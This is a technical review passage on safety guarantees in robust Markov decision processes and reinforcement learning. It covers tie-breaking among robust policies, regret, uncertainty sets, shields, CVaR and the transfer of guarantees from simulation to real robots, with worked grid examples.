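### Breaking ties between robust policies

Abate and colleagues object that worst-case reasoning treats the environment as an opponent, when it often isn't one. The wind around a drone, for example, doesn't depend on how the drone's policy works. A second problem is that several policies can have the same worst case and differ everywhere else.

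In their example, two actions may lead to a rewarding state. The first gets there with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.5. At ξ = 0, both actions earn nothing, so every policy is optimal in the worst case. For every ξ above 0, the second action is better. At ξ = 0.5, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the second action earns 6.2 and the first earns 4.5.

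One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. Abate and colleagues prove that every s-rectangular robust MDP has a best-effort policy that is also optimal in the worst case. Their algorithm first computes all worst-case optimal policies. If there are several, it keeps those with the best result under the most favourable model. If a tie remains, it compares how quickly the results change as the probabilities move away from the worst and the best case.

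They tested this on slippery grids in which a slip leaves the robot where it is and hitting an obstacle sends it back to the start. The robot has two actions for each direction, one that slips with a fixed probability p and one that slips with a probability between q and p. In the worst case, both slip with probability p. If p = 0.25 and q = 0.1, a route of 18 moves takes 24 steps on average with the first action, and the average could be as low as 20 with the second.

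The model checker PRISM broke these ties largely by the order in which the model listed the actions. On a grid of 100 cells, it chose the better action in 22% of cells when that action came second and in 90% when it came first. With the extra best-case calculation, the policy chose the better action in every cell. The calculation increased computing time from about 2 to 4 seconds on the smallest grid, and from 49 to 54 seconds on a grid of 10,000 cells.

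Abate and colleagues built these grids to contain a tie in every cell, and exact ties may be much less common elsewhere. The method also rejects any policy that is even slightly worse in the worst case, however much better it is otherwise. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to such near-ties.

### Minimizing regret

Minimax regret, which Lutz and colleagues use, is less pessimistic because it compares each result with the best possible one under the same model. Suppose reaching the end of the ledge is worth 1 and falling is worth −1. "Always step" is then worth 0.55 on average on a dry ledge and −0.34 on a wet one, while "always stay" is worth 0 on both. Staying has the better worst-case value. But staying has a regret of 0.55 if the ledge is dry, and stepping has a regret of only 0.34 if it is wet, so stepping has the smaller maximum regret.

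Low regret is therefore not a safety guarantee. On the wet ledge, the robot that steps falls 67% of the time.

Lutz and colleagues study cases in which the decision maker learns the true model shortly before the run and chooses from k policies prepared in advance. They prove that finding the best set of policies is NP-hard even for k = 1. In one test, a robot crosses a grid in either calm conditions or an unknown wind that pushes it one cell with probability 0.25. A policy optimized for the average of the five models had a largest regret of 1.16, a little over one extra step. The best single policy reduced this to 0.66.

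Their Frozen Lake test keeps the usual slips but makes the layout of holes uncertain. On the 4×4 map, they report a largest regret of 1.00 with one policy and 0 with two. Two are enough because the robot can safely follow the top row and right column in three of the seven layouts, and the left column and bottom row in three others, using the same trick as on the 8×8 map. In the last layout, holes cut off the goal, so every policy does equally badly.

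However, the regret of 1.00 for one policy doesn't fit the published rules. Under those rules, a single policy that lets the robot drift along the edges in either direction reaches the goal with probability at least 1/4 in each of the six solvable layouts, so its largest regret is about 0.75. A second policy still helps a great deal, but only if someone can identify the layout before the robot starts.

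### Where do the uncertainty sets come from?

A robust guarantee depends on its uncertainty set, which engineers often choose by hand. In 2019, Tessler and colleagues objected that it was unclear how to obtain such sets. Their own method needs only the number α, but someone still has to choose its value.

A common alternative is to consider every distribution within a distance ρ of a simulator's model. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses such a set to enforce safety limits on expected costs. The worst model for the main objective may not be the worst for a safety limit, so the algorithm evaluates each separately. When a violation exceeds a threshold, training reduces the largest violation. Otherwise, it improves the main objective. On a modified Frozen Lake, the algorithm took 160 seconds,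 compared with 454 to 620 seconds for an earlier method.

These limits apply to discounted costs, so they don't directly limit the probability of harm. With a discount factor of 0.9, an accident after 50 steps counts only about 0.5% as much as an immediate one.

The distance ρ is also hard to interpret. Ganguly and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the simulator's slip probability on the ledge is 0.05, then ρ = 0.02 allows slip probabilities up to about 0.1 and lowers the guaranteed probability of arriving from 0.774 to about 0.59. Doubling ρ lowers that probability to about 0.52. An engineer who picks ρ without doing this calculation has little idea what the guarantee covers.

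Recorded data can give the set a stated confidence level. The Clopper–Pearson interval, used earlier to estimate crash probabilities, also works for slip probabilities:

| Recorded steps | Slips | 95% interval for q | Probability of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.016 to 0.113 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.037 to 0.065 | 0.71 to 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.046 to 0.054 | 0.76 to 0.79 |

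Larger models need more data because all the intervals must hold at once. The 4×4 lake has 11 cells where the robot can act, with four actions each and three outcomes per action, so there are 132 probabilities to estimate. For 95% confidence that all the intervals hold, the Bonferroni correction requires about 99.96% confidence in each one. With 1,000 recorded moves for every cell and action, or 44,000 in total, the intervals run from about 0.28 to 0.39.

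If the slip pattern is the same everywhere, the engineer can pool all 44,000 moves and narrow the intervals to about 0.328 to 0.339. Pooling relies on this shared pattern, which rectangularity ignores. But with intervals this narrow, letting the probabilities vary independently between cells makes the worst case only slightly more pessimistic.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm uses simulated runs to calculate upper and lower bounds on a policy's value, which both hold simultaneously with a stated probability. The bounds account for uncertainty about the rewards and transitions, but the algorithm takes the probability of an adversarial action as given. For S states, A actions and H steps per run, the number of runs needed for an accuracy of ε grows roughly as S·A·H³/ε². On a cliff grid with 48 cells, four actions and 100 steps per run, this formula gives 192 million runs for an accuracy of 1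 on a scale from 0 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A confidence level accounts only for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative of the conditions in which it was recorded. If all 1,000 steps in the ledge example came from dry days, the interval from 0.037 to 0.065 would not contain the slip probability on a wet day. The robot would supposedly be guaranteed to arrive with probability 0.71, but on a wet ledge it would arrive with probability 0.328.

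## Can one policy satisfy both criteria?

One policy can satisfy both criteria if more than one policy achieves the worst-case guarantee. On the 8×8 Frozen Lake map, for example, the route along the edge surely avoids every hole and reaches the goal with probability 1. On the 4×4 map, the only surely safe policy stays in the top row, so there is no way to improve the average while keeping the guarantee.

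### A guaranteed limit and a good average

*Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) calls the general problem beyond-worst-case synthesis. An engineer sets a limit that must hold for every outcome, however improbable. A program looks among the policies that respect this limit for the one with the best expected value under a probabilistic model.

The commuter from earlier must never take more than an hour. Cycling all the way meets this limit and averages 45 minutes. A better policy is to go to the station and cycle only if the train is delayed three times in a row, which always takes less than an hour and averages about 37.5 minutes.

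Bruyère and colleagues let an adversary make moves that have probability 0 in the probabilistic model, so the worst-case limit can cover those moves too. A policy that meets the limit will therefore still meet it if the probabilities are wrong, although its average may be worse.

A smaller example, with numbers from one of their proofs, illustrates the method. A robot has to get past a jammed door. Each attempt to open it takes 2 minutes and succeeds with probability 1/2, while a detour always takes 6 minutes. The total time must stay below 13 minutes.

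| Attempts before the detour | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 12 |
| no limit | 4 | none |

An immediate detour has the best worst case, while trying the door until it opens has the best average. With the limit of 13 minutes, the best policy is to try the door three times and then take the detour.

To find this policy, the algorithm first adds the time used so far to the state, so "at the door" becomes "at the door after 0 minutes", "at the door after 2 minutes" and so on. It then works backwards, much like the marking algorithm for safety, and removes every move after which an adversary could push the total to 13 minutes or more. After 6 minutes, for instance, only the detour remains, because another failed attempt would leave the robot at the door after 8 minutes, and the detour would then end at 14.

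Every policy in the reduced model respects the limit, so the algorithm can put the probabilities back and minimize the average remaining time:

- after 6 minutes: 6
- after 4 minutes: min(6, 2 + 6/2) = 5
- after 2 minutes: min(6, 2 + 5/2) = 4.5
- at the start: min(6, 2 + 4.5/2) = 4.25

The policy needs memory because the robot faces the same door each time but must eventually stop trying. Bruyère and colleagues extend the example to limits of 17, 21 and so on, with a longer detour each time, and the best number of attempts rises to 4, 5 and so on. The memory needed can therefore grow in proportion to the limit. Tracking the time also enlarges the model, which could grow from 1,000 states to about 3.6 million with a limit of 3,600 seconds. Counting in whole minutes and rounding every duration up would reduce this to about 61,000 states and keep the guarantee valid.

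For either criterion alone, a program can find the best policy in polynomial time, and the policy needs no memory, but the combined problem is NP-hard. The algorithm above is pseudo-polynomial, meaning its running time is polynomial in the numerical value of the limit but can be exponential in its number of digits.

For a system that runs forever, payoff is often measured as an average per step, and guaranteeing a minimum may then barely reduce its expected payoff. Bruyère and colleagues alternate between two policies. The system follows the policy with the best expected payoff for K steps. If it has fallen behind the required minimum, it switches to the policy with the best worst case for L steps, which is long enough to make up the loss. As K grows, the probability of falling behind shrinks exponentially, while L grows only polynomially. Therefore, in any part of the model where the system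 can stay and can guarantee the minimum, its expected payoff can come as close as desired to the best achievable without the guarantee.

All of this requires a limit that some policy can guarantee. When none can, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, ordinary worst-case synthesis returns only "unrealizable". They argue that a good system should still try to succeed whenever its environment allows it. One way to do this is to weaken the guarantee. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) also maximizes the expected value under a guarantee that holds only with probability 1 or with a stated lower probability. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines a sure guarantee with an almost-sure one, as the route along the edge of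 the 8×8 lake does.

### Random slips in an adversarial environment

Beyond-worst-case synthesis applies both criteria to the same events. The trembling-hand problem applies the average-case criterion to the agent's own random slips and the worst-case criterion to its adversarial environment. The name comes from game theory, where a player with a trembling hand occasionally makes an unintended move.

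In the model of Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*, an agent that intends action a in state s takes action b with a known probability err(b | s, a), like the misfire probabilities N(b | s, a) introduced earlier. The environment then picks the next state from a set F(s, b). The best plan maximizes the lowest probability of success that the environment can force:

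V(s) = max over a of Σ err(b | s, a) · min over s′ in F(s, b) of V(s′),

where the sum runs over the actions b. For example, suppose an action goes as intended with probability 0.9, and the environment can then choose between states worth 1 and 0.8. With probability 0.1 the agent slips, and the choice is between states worth 0.5 and 0.2. The action is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the slip were adversarial too, it would be worth only 0.2.

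The minimum is inside the sum because the environment responds after the slip. A program therefore only has to find the smallest value in each set, which is easier than searching over probability distributions, as a general robust MDP requires. If every set contains a single state, the model is an ordinary MDP.

The goals can be more complicated than reaching a state. Yu and colleagues write goals in a logic for finite sequences of events, translate each formula into a small automaton, and add the automaton's state to the model to track progress.

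They tested the method on a robot that builds an arch from two to six blocks. The robot may pick up the wrong block or put it in the wrong place, and a person may interfere by moving blocks. They allowed at most K human moves, because a person who could interfere forever would make the task impossible. For five blocks, their encoding has up to 2^30, or about a billion, states. After removing impossible states, such as those with a block in two places at once, and adding a count of the human moves, they had 1,724 states for K = 3 and 3,879 for K = 8. Computing the plan took 46 seconds for K = 3 and 347 seconds for K = 8, so the time grew much faster than the number of states.

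These experiments measured computing time, not how often the robot succeeds. The arch may also be an easy case for the criterion. Without a time limit, slips should only delay success, because the robot can move a misplaced block again and the person eventually runs out of moves. A task with irreversible mistakes would be a harder test.

### Shields

A shield is a program that checks actions at run time and overrides those it does not allow. It works with any policy, even one that is still learning, but it needs a model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two arrangements. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, and a post-shield replaces any forbidden action the policy chooses.

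A strict shield blocks every action that the backward marking algorithm marks, because each could lead to an unavoidable risk of harm. From a safe starting state, the shield guarantees that harm never occurs, and it never interferes with a policy that is already surely safe. On the 4×4 lake, however, it would keep the robot in the top row forever.

A probabilistic shield allows some risk. Let R(s′) be the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state s′. The risk of an action is

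risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s′),

and the shield allows the action if this is at most a limit δ. If no action qualifies, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the least risky ones.

This limit applies to each decision and does not bound the risk of the whole run. On the ledge with q = 0.1, the robot can always stop safely after a successful step, so each step has a risk of 0.1. A shield with δ = 0.1 therefore allows every step, and the robot falls in 41% of walks. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that their shield does not account for the risk already taken, which keeps the computation manageable.

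On the 4×4 lake, a small change in δ determines whether the robot can arrive. At the start, every action except "up" has a risk of 1/84, or about 1.2%. With δ = 1%, the shield keeps the robot in the top row, so it never arrives. With δ = 2%, the robot may leave the top row. No action below that row meets the limit, so the shield allows the least risky ones, which the best policy also chooses. The robot then arrives with probability 82% and falls with probability 18%, almost nine times the limit. To keep the total probability of falling at 5%, the robot could follow the best policy with probability 0.28 and otherwise stay in the top row, but it would arrive only 23% of the time.

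### Can a shield limit the total risk?

A shield that limits the total risk has to block some acceptable policies. For example, suppose a robot enters room A or room B with probability 1/2 each. Each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the maximum permitted probability of harm is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, whichever room it is. Taking it in both always ends in harm, so the shield must block the fatal action in at least one room, which rules out an acceptable policy.

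When the robot is in room A, the run doesn't show what it would have done in room B. A shield that allows the fatal action in both rooms is unsafe, and one that blocks it in either room interferes with an acceptable policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) uses an example of this kind to prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone.

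An alternative is to decide in advance how to divide the permitted risk, such as by allowing the fatal action only in room A. One version starts with a strict shield and, after each run, allows more of the choices the agent tried to make, as long as the most harmful policy the shield would then permit stays within the risk limit. The shield can change only between runs. If it could change during a run, it might allow the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered, and every run could end in harm.

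Heck and colleagues compared shields on four small tasks with three kinds of agent. The table shows results for the agent that pursued reward and ignored safety, with the probability of harm limited to 20%. Each shield's column gives the probability of harm, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The local shield allows or blocks each action separately, based on how much that action adds to the lowest achievable risk.

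| Task | Harm without a shield | Strict | Local | Updated after each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 13% | 0%, 2% | 13%, 74% | 13%, 94% |
| Power management | 48% | 0%, 77% | 48%, 100% | 6%, 87% |
| Drone, small map | 24% | 0%, 21% | 24%, 100% | 16%, 54% |
| Drone, large map | 91% | 0%, 16% | 14%, 92% | 20%, 73% |

The local shield exceeded the limit in two of the four tasks. In many models it behaved either like the strict shield or as if there were no shield, much like the shield on the 4×4 lake. On the large drone map it led to less harm and blocked fewer choices than the updated shield, but only the updated shield guaranteed in advance that the limit would be met.

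The share of choices a shield allows is only a rough guide to task success, because some blocked actions are essential and others are easy to replace. Still, the strict shield allowed only 2% of choices in the corridor, which shows how little of its plan an agent may be able to carry out. The updated shield required modest extra computation. On the small drone map, it handled about 700 decisions per second, compared with 2,700 for the strict shield.

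Another way to bound the total risk is to give the robot a risk budget. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the remaining permitted risk to the state, so every policy within the shield meets the overall limit. On the ledge with q = 0.1 and a limit of 0.2, the budget x after the first successful step satisfies 0.1 + 0.9x = 0.2, so x is 0.111. After the second step it is 0.012, which is less than the 0.1 risk of another step. The robot can randomize whether to take that step, but most of the time it will have to stop partway. To attempt the full crossing every time, it needs a limit of at least 0.41.

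*RECREG* (2026) instead gives each step t a risk budget ε_t, and the budgets sum to at most ε. The shield lets the learned policy act only if a backup policy could then keep the probability of harm below ε_t. Suppose ε is 1%, and the budgets start at 0.5% and halve at each step. By the tenth step, the budget is about one in 100,000, so from then on the backup policy makes almost every decision that carries any risk.

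All these guarantees assume correct transition probabilities. If the risk of an action is known only to be between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it, as Brorholt and colleagues explain. A cautious shield can prevent an agent from collecting the data that would narrow the interval. But *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shields built from single estimates of the probabilities can violate safety. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its shield from intervals and proves that, with a stated confidence, every action it allows meets the limit in the true environment. The shield also blocks some actions that would have been safe enough. *ProSh* (2025) works without a model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a neural network has learned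 the risk of a backup policy.

### Limits on expected cost and on the worst few per cent

Many learning methods limit the expected cost of a run by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever the policy exceeds the limit. Such a limit permits rare disasters if the other runs have low enough costs. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction of runs, is stricter. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025) write CVaR as a weighted average in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*. For a level β, outcomes in the worst 1 − β share have a weight of 1/(1 − β), and all others have a weight of 0. At β = 0.95, the worst 5% of runs have a weight of 20.

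Worst-case and average-case measures can rank policies differently. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that incurs no penalty on 99% of runs and a penalty of 100 on the remaining 1%, or a detour that always incurs a penalty of 2. The shortcut has the lower average penalty, 1 compared with 2, but the detour has the better worst case because its penalty never exceeds 2.

| Route | Expected cost | CVaR, worst 5% | Highest cost |
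|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A limit of 1.5 on the expected cost allows the shortcut and rules out the detour, while a limit of 10 on the CVaR does the reverse. The shortcut's CVaR is 20 because its worst 5% of runs consists of the 1% of all runs that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing.

CVaR can still fail to distinguish a rare disaster from a smaller, more frequent loss. A third route that costs 1,000,000 once in a million runs, and otherwise nothing, has the same expected cost and the same CVaR as the shortcut. Their CVaRs differ only when the fraction is much smaller. Over the worst one in a million runs, CVaR is 100 for the shortcut and 1,000,000 for the third route. CVaR equals the average cost when the fraction includes all runs, and approaches the worst-case cost as the fraction shrinks towards 0.

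If all harms count equally, CVaR adds nothing to a threshold guarantee. Suppose a harmful run has a loss of 1 and any other run has a loss of 0. If harm has probability p, the CVaR is p/(1 − β), or 1 if p is larger than 1 − β. For the worst 5% of runs (β = 0.95), limiting the CVaR to 0.2 is the same as limiting the probability of harm to 1%. CVaR is useful when some harms are much worse than others.

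An engineer also has to state which set of outcomes or models the worst fraction is taken from. Wang and colleagues apply measures such as CVaR to uncertainty about the model, so the worst 5% refers to plausible transition probabilities, not to unlucky runs. For general loss functions, their problem usually has no Bellman equation, so they improve the policy in small steps. These steps may end at a local optimum that a very different policy would outperform.

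### Safety as a long-run average

An average can also express the probability of staying safe forever. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) assigns a reward of 1 to each step in a safe state and 0 to each step in an unsafe one, and alters the model so that the system can never leave an unsafe state. A run that never fails then has a long-run average reward of 1, while a run that fails has an average of 0, however late the failure, because only finitely many steps come before it. The highest expected average from a state is therefore the highest probability of staying safe forever from that state.

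A discount factor would blur this distinction by giving late failures little weight. The average needs no discount factor, and solving a linear program gives its value for all states at once. On the 4×4 lake, the value would be 1 in the top row and 25/28, or about 0.89, at (2,1). State (2,1) fails the worst-case criterion, and the average also shows how far from safe it is.

Omidi and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum and on a simple object pushed by a force, each divided into a grid of at least 25,000 states. Lowering the required probability of safety from 1 to 0.4 almost doubled the number of acceptable states for the pendulum but added few for the object, so the benefit of accepting more risk depends on the system. The linear program also scaled better with the number of states than the value iteration used in an earlier, discounted method.

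Omidi and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from 100 simulated steps for each state and action. This was probably enough to find the extreme disturbances in these tests, because the noise was cut off at no more than one standard deviation and reached each extreme on at least 16% of steps. But 100 samples have a 37% chance of missing an outcome with probability 1%, so in a system with rarer extremes, a computed safety probability of 1 would not be a worst-case guarantee. The method also addresses only safety, and Omidi and colleagues leave choosing a useful policy among the safe ones to future work.

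## What carries over from small grids to real systems, and what does not?

A calculation on a small grid can establish a theorem, the correctness of an algorithm, a qualitative effect or a numerical result. Theorems carry over best to real systems, while numerical results hardly carry over at all.

A theorem holds for a system of any size that meets its assumptions. The inequality behind supermartingale certificates applies to an aircraft just as it does to the robot on the walkway, if someone can find a suitable function V for the aircraft. A theorem may fail when a system violates one of its assumptions, such as having finitely many states. For example, changing the slip rates never affects an almost-sure guarantee in a finite model, but it can on an infinite line.

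An algorithm proven correct also gives correct answers on large models, if it finishes. Vinzent and colleagues' program did not finish half of its 32 analyses, on tasks much simpler than driving. Correct answers on a few grids are weaker evidence than a proof, because an error in the algorithm may affect its answers only on unusual models.

Qualitative effects in small grids, such as noise making a detour worthwhile, suggest what to look for in a real system, but they need testing there. Training with noise helped some agents and hurt those in the Pac-Man maze. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which searches for failures in simulated pick-and-place tasks, cites earlier work suggesting that the causes of failure transfer well even when the thresholds differ. For example, a simulator may correctly predict that a gripper drops heavy objects but give the wrong weight limit.

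A failure probability applies only to the map, kind of noise and policy it was calculated for, so a figure from a grid gives no information about an aircraft. On the same 4×4 map, the best probability of success ranged from 0.706 to 1 depending on how the robot slipped. Two of Gross's taxi networks went from certain success to certain failure when the number of jobs rose from two to three.

### Six assumptions that real systems break

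A program can list every state on a grid. A system with n variables that each take k values has k^n states, so every extra variable multiplies the number of states by k.

| System | Variables | States, 10 values each | States, 100 values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a flat map | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Quadrotor (small drone) | 12 | 1 trillion | 10^24 |

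Ten values for each of the drone's 12 variables is very coarse. If the drone's position spans 8 metres along each axis, each interval is 80 cm wide. Even at this resolution, storing one eight-byte number per state would take 8 terabytes. With 100 values per variable, it would take 8 trillion terabytes. The largest Racetrack model had almost 150 million states, fewer than a 12-variable model with five values per variable. Listing every state is hopeless if the state includes a camera image, since a 256-by-256-pixel colour image has about 10^473,000 possible values.

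Worst-case guarantees are harder to carry over to huge models than average-case estimates, because simulation can still estimate the probability of harm but can't prove that harm is impossible.

The rules of Frozen Lake also state the slip probabilities, whereas someone has to estimate those of a real machine. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) estimated them for underwater vehicles in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, applying conservative statistical methods to the vehicles' operating records. Errors in the probabilities weaken average-case guarantees but don't affect worst-case ones. Omitting a rare outcome from the model, however, can invalidate a worst-case guarantee while barely changing an average-case one. If the model leaves out a fault that occurs on one step in a million, a claim that harm is impossible may be false, but the probability of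 harm within 1,000 steps is wrong by at most 0.001.

The assumption that noise is independent matters only for average-case results, because a worst-case proof already lets the adversary repeat the same misfire. *RoboVerify* (2026), a system that checks a robot's candidate actions before it carries one out, compares the observed success rate with q^n, the probability of succeeding in n independent rounds that each succeed with probability q. Fitting this formula to the results gives a failure probability per round of 5.7% without checking and 1.7% with it. Over a recovery of 20 rounds, checking therefore raises the predicted success rate from 31% to 71%. But the rounds are not fully independent, because a wrong decision leaves the robot in a state where later decisions are harder. The fitted values include some of this effect, whereas a failure rate measured on isolated decisions would not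 and could be too optimistic.

The robot on the lake always knows which cell it is in. A robot on a walkway with a drop on both sides may have a sensor that detects edges but can't tell left from right. If 99% of edge readings come from the left edge, moving right after one is safe 99% of the time. The worst-case criterion rules out both moves, so poor observation limits it more than it limits the average-case criterion, although calculating the average-case figure requires knowing how often each edge produces the reading.

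A policy that remembers earlier readings may be able to work out which edge it is at, but memory makes verification harder because the tools have to cover every memory state that could arise. Marzari and colleagues explain that standard enclosures also include memory states that no real history could produce, which can cause false alarms.

Real environments also change. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that learned its model mainly in a warehouse's main corridor. The model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts that drive there. A new hazard like this can invalidate both worst-case and average-case guarantees. Gradual changes, such as a floor wearing smooth, weaken average-case guarantees more than worst-case ones, because they change the slip rates. As part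 of a research agenda that has not been tested as a system, Delgrange proposes that robots keep measuring the error of their models and treat poorly explored routes as uncertified.

Before a policy can be verified as safe, someone must specify which states are unsafe. On a grid, these are marked with an H, but they can be harder to specify in a real system. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) verify rules about distances to obstacles, but note that their method can't express a rule such as keeping a glass cup away from the edge of a table, because recognizing the cup takes more than a distance sensor.

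Whether even a simple property holds can depend on when and how someone checks it. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that control smart-home lights. All 240 light trials passed in a simulator, but a camera caught 42 failures, each lasting less than a second. Once the lights had settled, every check passed. This kind of delay is harmless with a lamp, which is why Zhan and colleagues used one, but it might not be with a heater. A second simulator gave the same results as the first on the cases they shared, so comparing simulators would not have exposed the problem.

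When unsafe states are hard to define, worst-case guarantees are affected more than average-case estimates. A proof requires an exact definition, but a person or a camera can detect failures in sampled runs well enough to estimate a failure rate without one.

### Carrying a probability across a model error

A small error in the model's transition probabilities need not invalidate an average-case guarantee. Suppose that in every state, the model's distribution of the next state is within total variation distance ε of the real one, meaning that the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most ε. Then the probability of harm within H steps differs by at most Hε between the model and the real system.

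To see why, imagine running both side by side from the same state under the same policy. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* relies on a standard fact: the 2026 paper recalls that two random draws can be linked so that they differ with a probability equal to the total variation distance. While the two runs are in the same state, each step therefore separates them with probability at most ε. If they never separate, harm occurs in both or in neither. This gives

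|P_real(harm) − P_model(harm)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

Suppose the slip probability on the ledge is 0.01 in the model and 0.02 in reality, so ε is 0.01. Over five steps, the bound is 0.05. The actual difference is 0.047, because the robot arrives with probability 0.904 instead of 0.951.

The bound becomes useless quickly. For ε = 0.001, it grows as follows:

| Steps | Hε | 1 − (1 − ε)^H |
|---|---|---|
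| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00996 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.99995 |

A controller that makes ten decisions a second reaches 1,000 steps in under two minutes. The bound is then 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. With a real safety limit, the bound stops being useful much sooner. If the model gives a probability of harm of 0 and the limit is 0.1%, an ε of 0.001 covers only one step. Covering an hour would require an ε below three in a hundred million, as in the earlier calculation of permitted risk per decision. Confirming this for a single state and action would take about 100 million trials without a discrepancy.

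*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the sharper form in the last column by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap after each step. The older approach adds up the errors as if the distributions could keep losing overlap forever. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and ε is 0.05. The total discounted reward can't exceed 100, but the old bound on its error is 495, compared with 83 for the new one.

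No general bound can be tighter, as Lobel and Parr's example shows. In one model, the system stays in a good state forever, while in the other it leaves for a bad state with probability ε at each step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that a tighter analysis of the gap is impossible, so improvements must come from how a simulator is learned.

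Knowing where the model is wrong can tighten the bound. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the model. Suppose a model of the 4×4 lake is wrong by 0.1, but only in cell (1,2). The best policy visits that cell 9/17 times per run on average, so the model's estimate of its probability of success is off by at most 0.053, however long the runs last.

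### What a worst-case guarantee needs instead

A small total variation distance between the model and the real system can't preserve a guarantee that holds for every outcome, because any distance ε above 0 allows an outcome that the model omits. A worst-case proof needs a limit on how far the real next state can be from the predicted one, so that it can treat the difference as a bounded disturbance.

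Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimated a limit on the gap between a simple mathematical model of a small wheeled robot and a detailed simulator. Under a controller from earlier work, which used an estimate of the gap that assumed no noise, the robot hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. With the new estimate, which allowed for noise, it hit none in 1,000 runs.

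The formal guarantee is weaker than this result because it covers only the expected path, with about 96% confidence. An expected path can pass between two obstacles even if individual runs hit them. The estimate of the gap is also very loose, since it allows a position error of 0.11 per step, while the robot can drive only 0.01 in that time. Sangeerth and colleagues did not test a physical robot, so the gap between the simulator and reality is unknown.

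Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a safety guarantee that doesn't require a bound on the simulator's error. The simulator's quality affects only how much real data a policy needs to pass a test. They checked this on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators.

### A statistical certificate taken to hardware

In August 2026, a study carried statistically verified policies from simulation to physical machines. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, used a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor. Their method has four steps:

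1. Use a simplified linear model to calculate a small region of safe starting states.
2. Train a neural network on sampled starting states and disturbances.
3. Simulate new random runs, and if any fail, add them to the training set and train again.
4. Once no run fails, enlarge the region and repeat.

A policy passes if, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of runs violate a safety limit or fall short of a stated performance level. By the formula for harmless runs, that takes 459 runs without a failure. The final regions had 6.14 times the volume of the initial ones for the cart and 224 times for the quadrotor. Both correspond to stretching the region by about 57% in each direction, because the cart has four variables and the quadrotor has 12.

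The 99% confidence applies to one verification attempt. An unsafe candidate has up to a 1% chance of passing each check by luck. If 50 unsafe candidates were checked during training, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 39%.

Curcio and colleagues trained one version of each policy without noise and another with small independent errors in its observations and actions. They then compared both with a linear controller on the real machines, first in still air and then with a powerful fan blowing. The table shows how many steps the cart took to settle in runs of 1,000 steps, at 50 steps per second.

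| Starting distance | Linear controller, still air / fan | Trained without noise, still air / fan | Trained with noise, still air / fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 953 / 922 | 770 / 910 | 58 / 72 |
| 0.20 m | 1,000 / 969 | 699 / 948 | 72 / 86 |
| 0.28 m | 967 / 118 | 941 / 1,000 | 85 / 62 |

The policy trained with noise usually settled about ten times as fast. On the quadrotor, it also had the smallest average tracking error with and without the fan. The linear controller failed when the fan was on. The benefit of training with noise therefore carried over, even though a fan pushes steadily and the training noise was independent from step to step.

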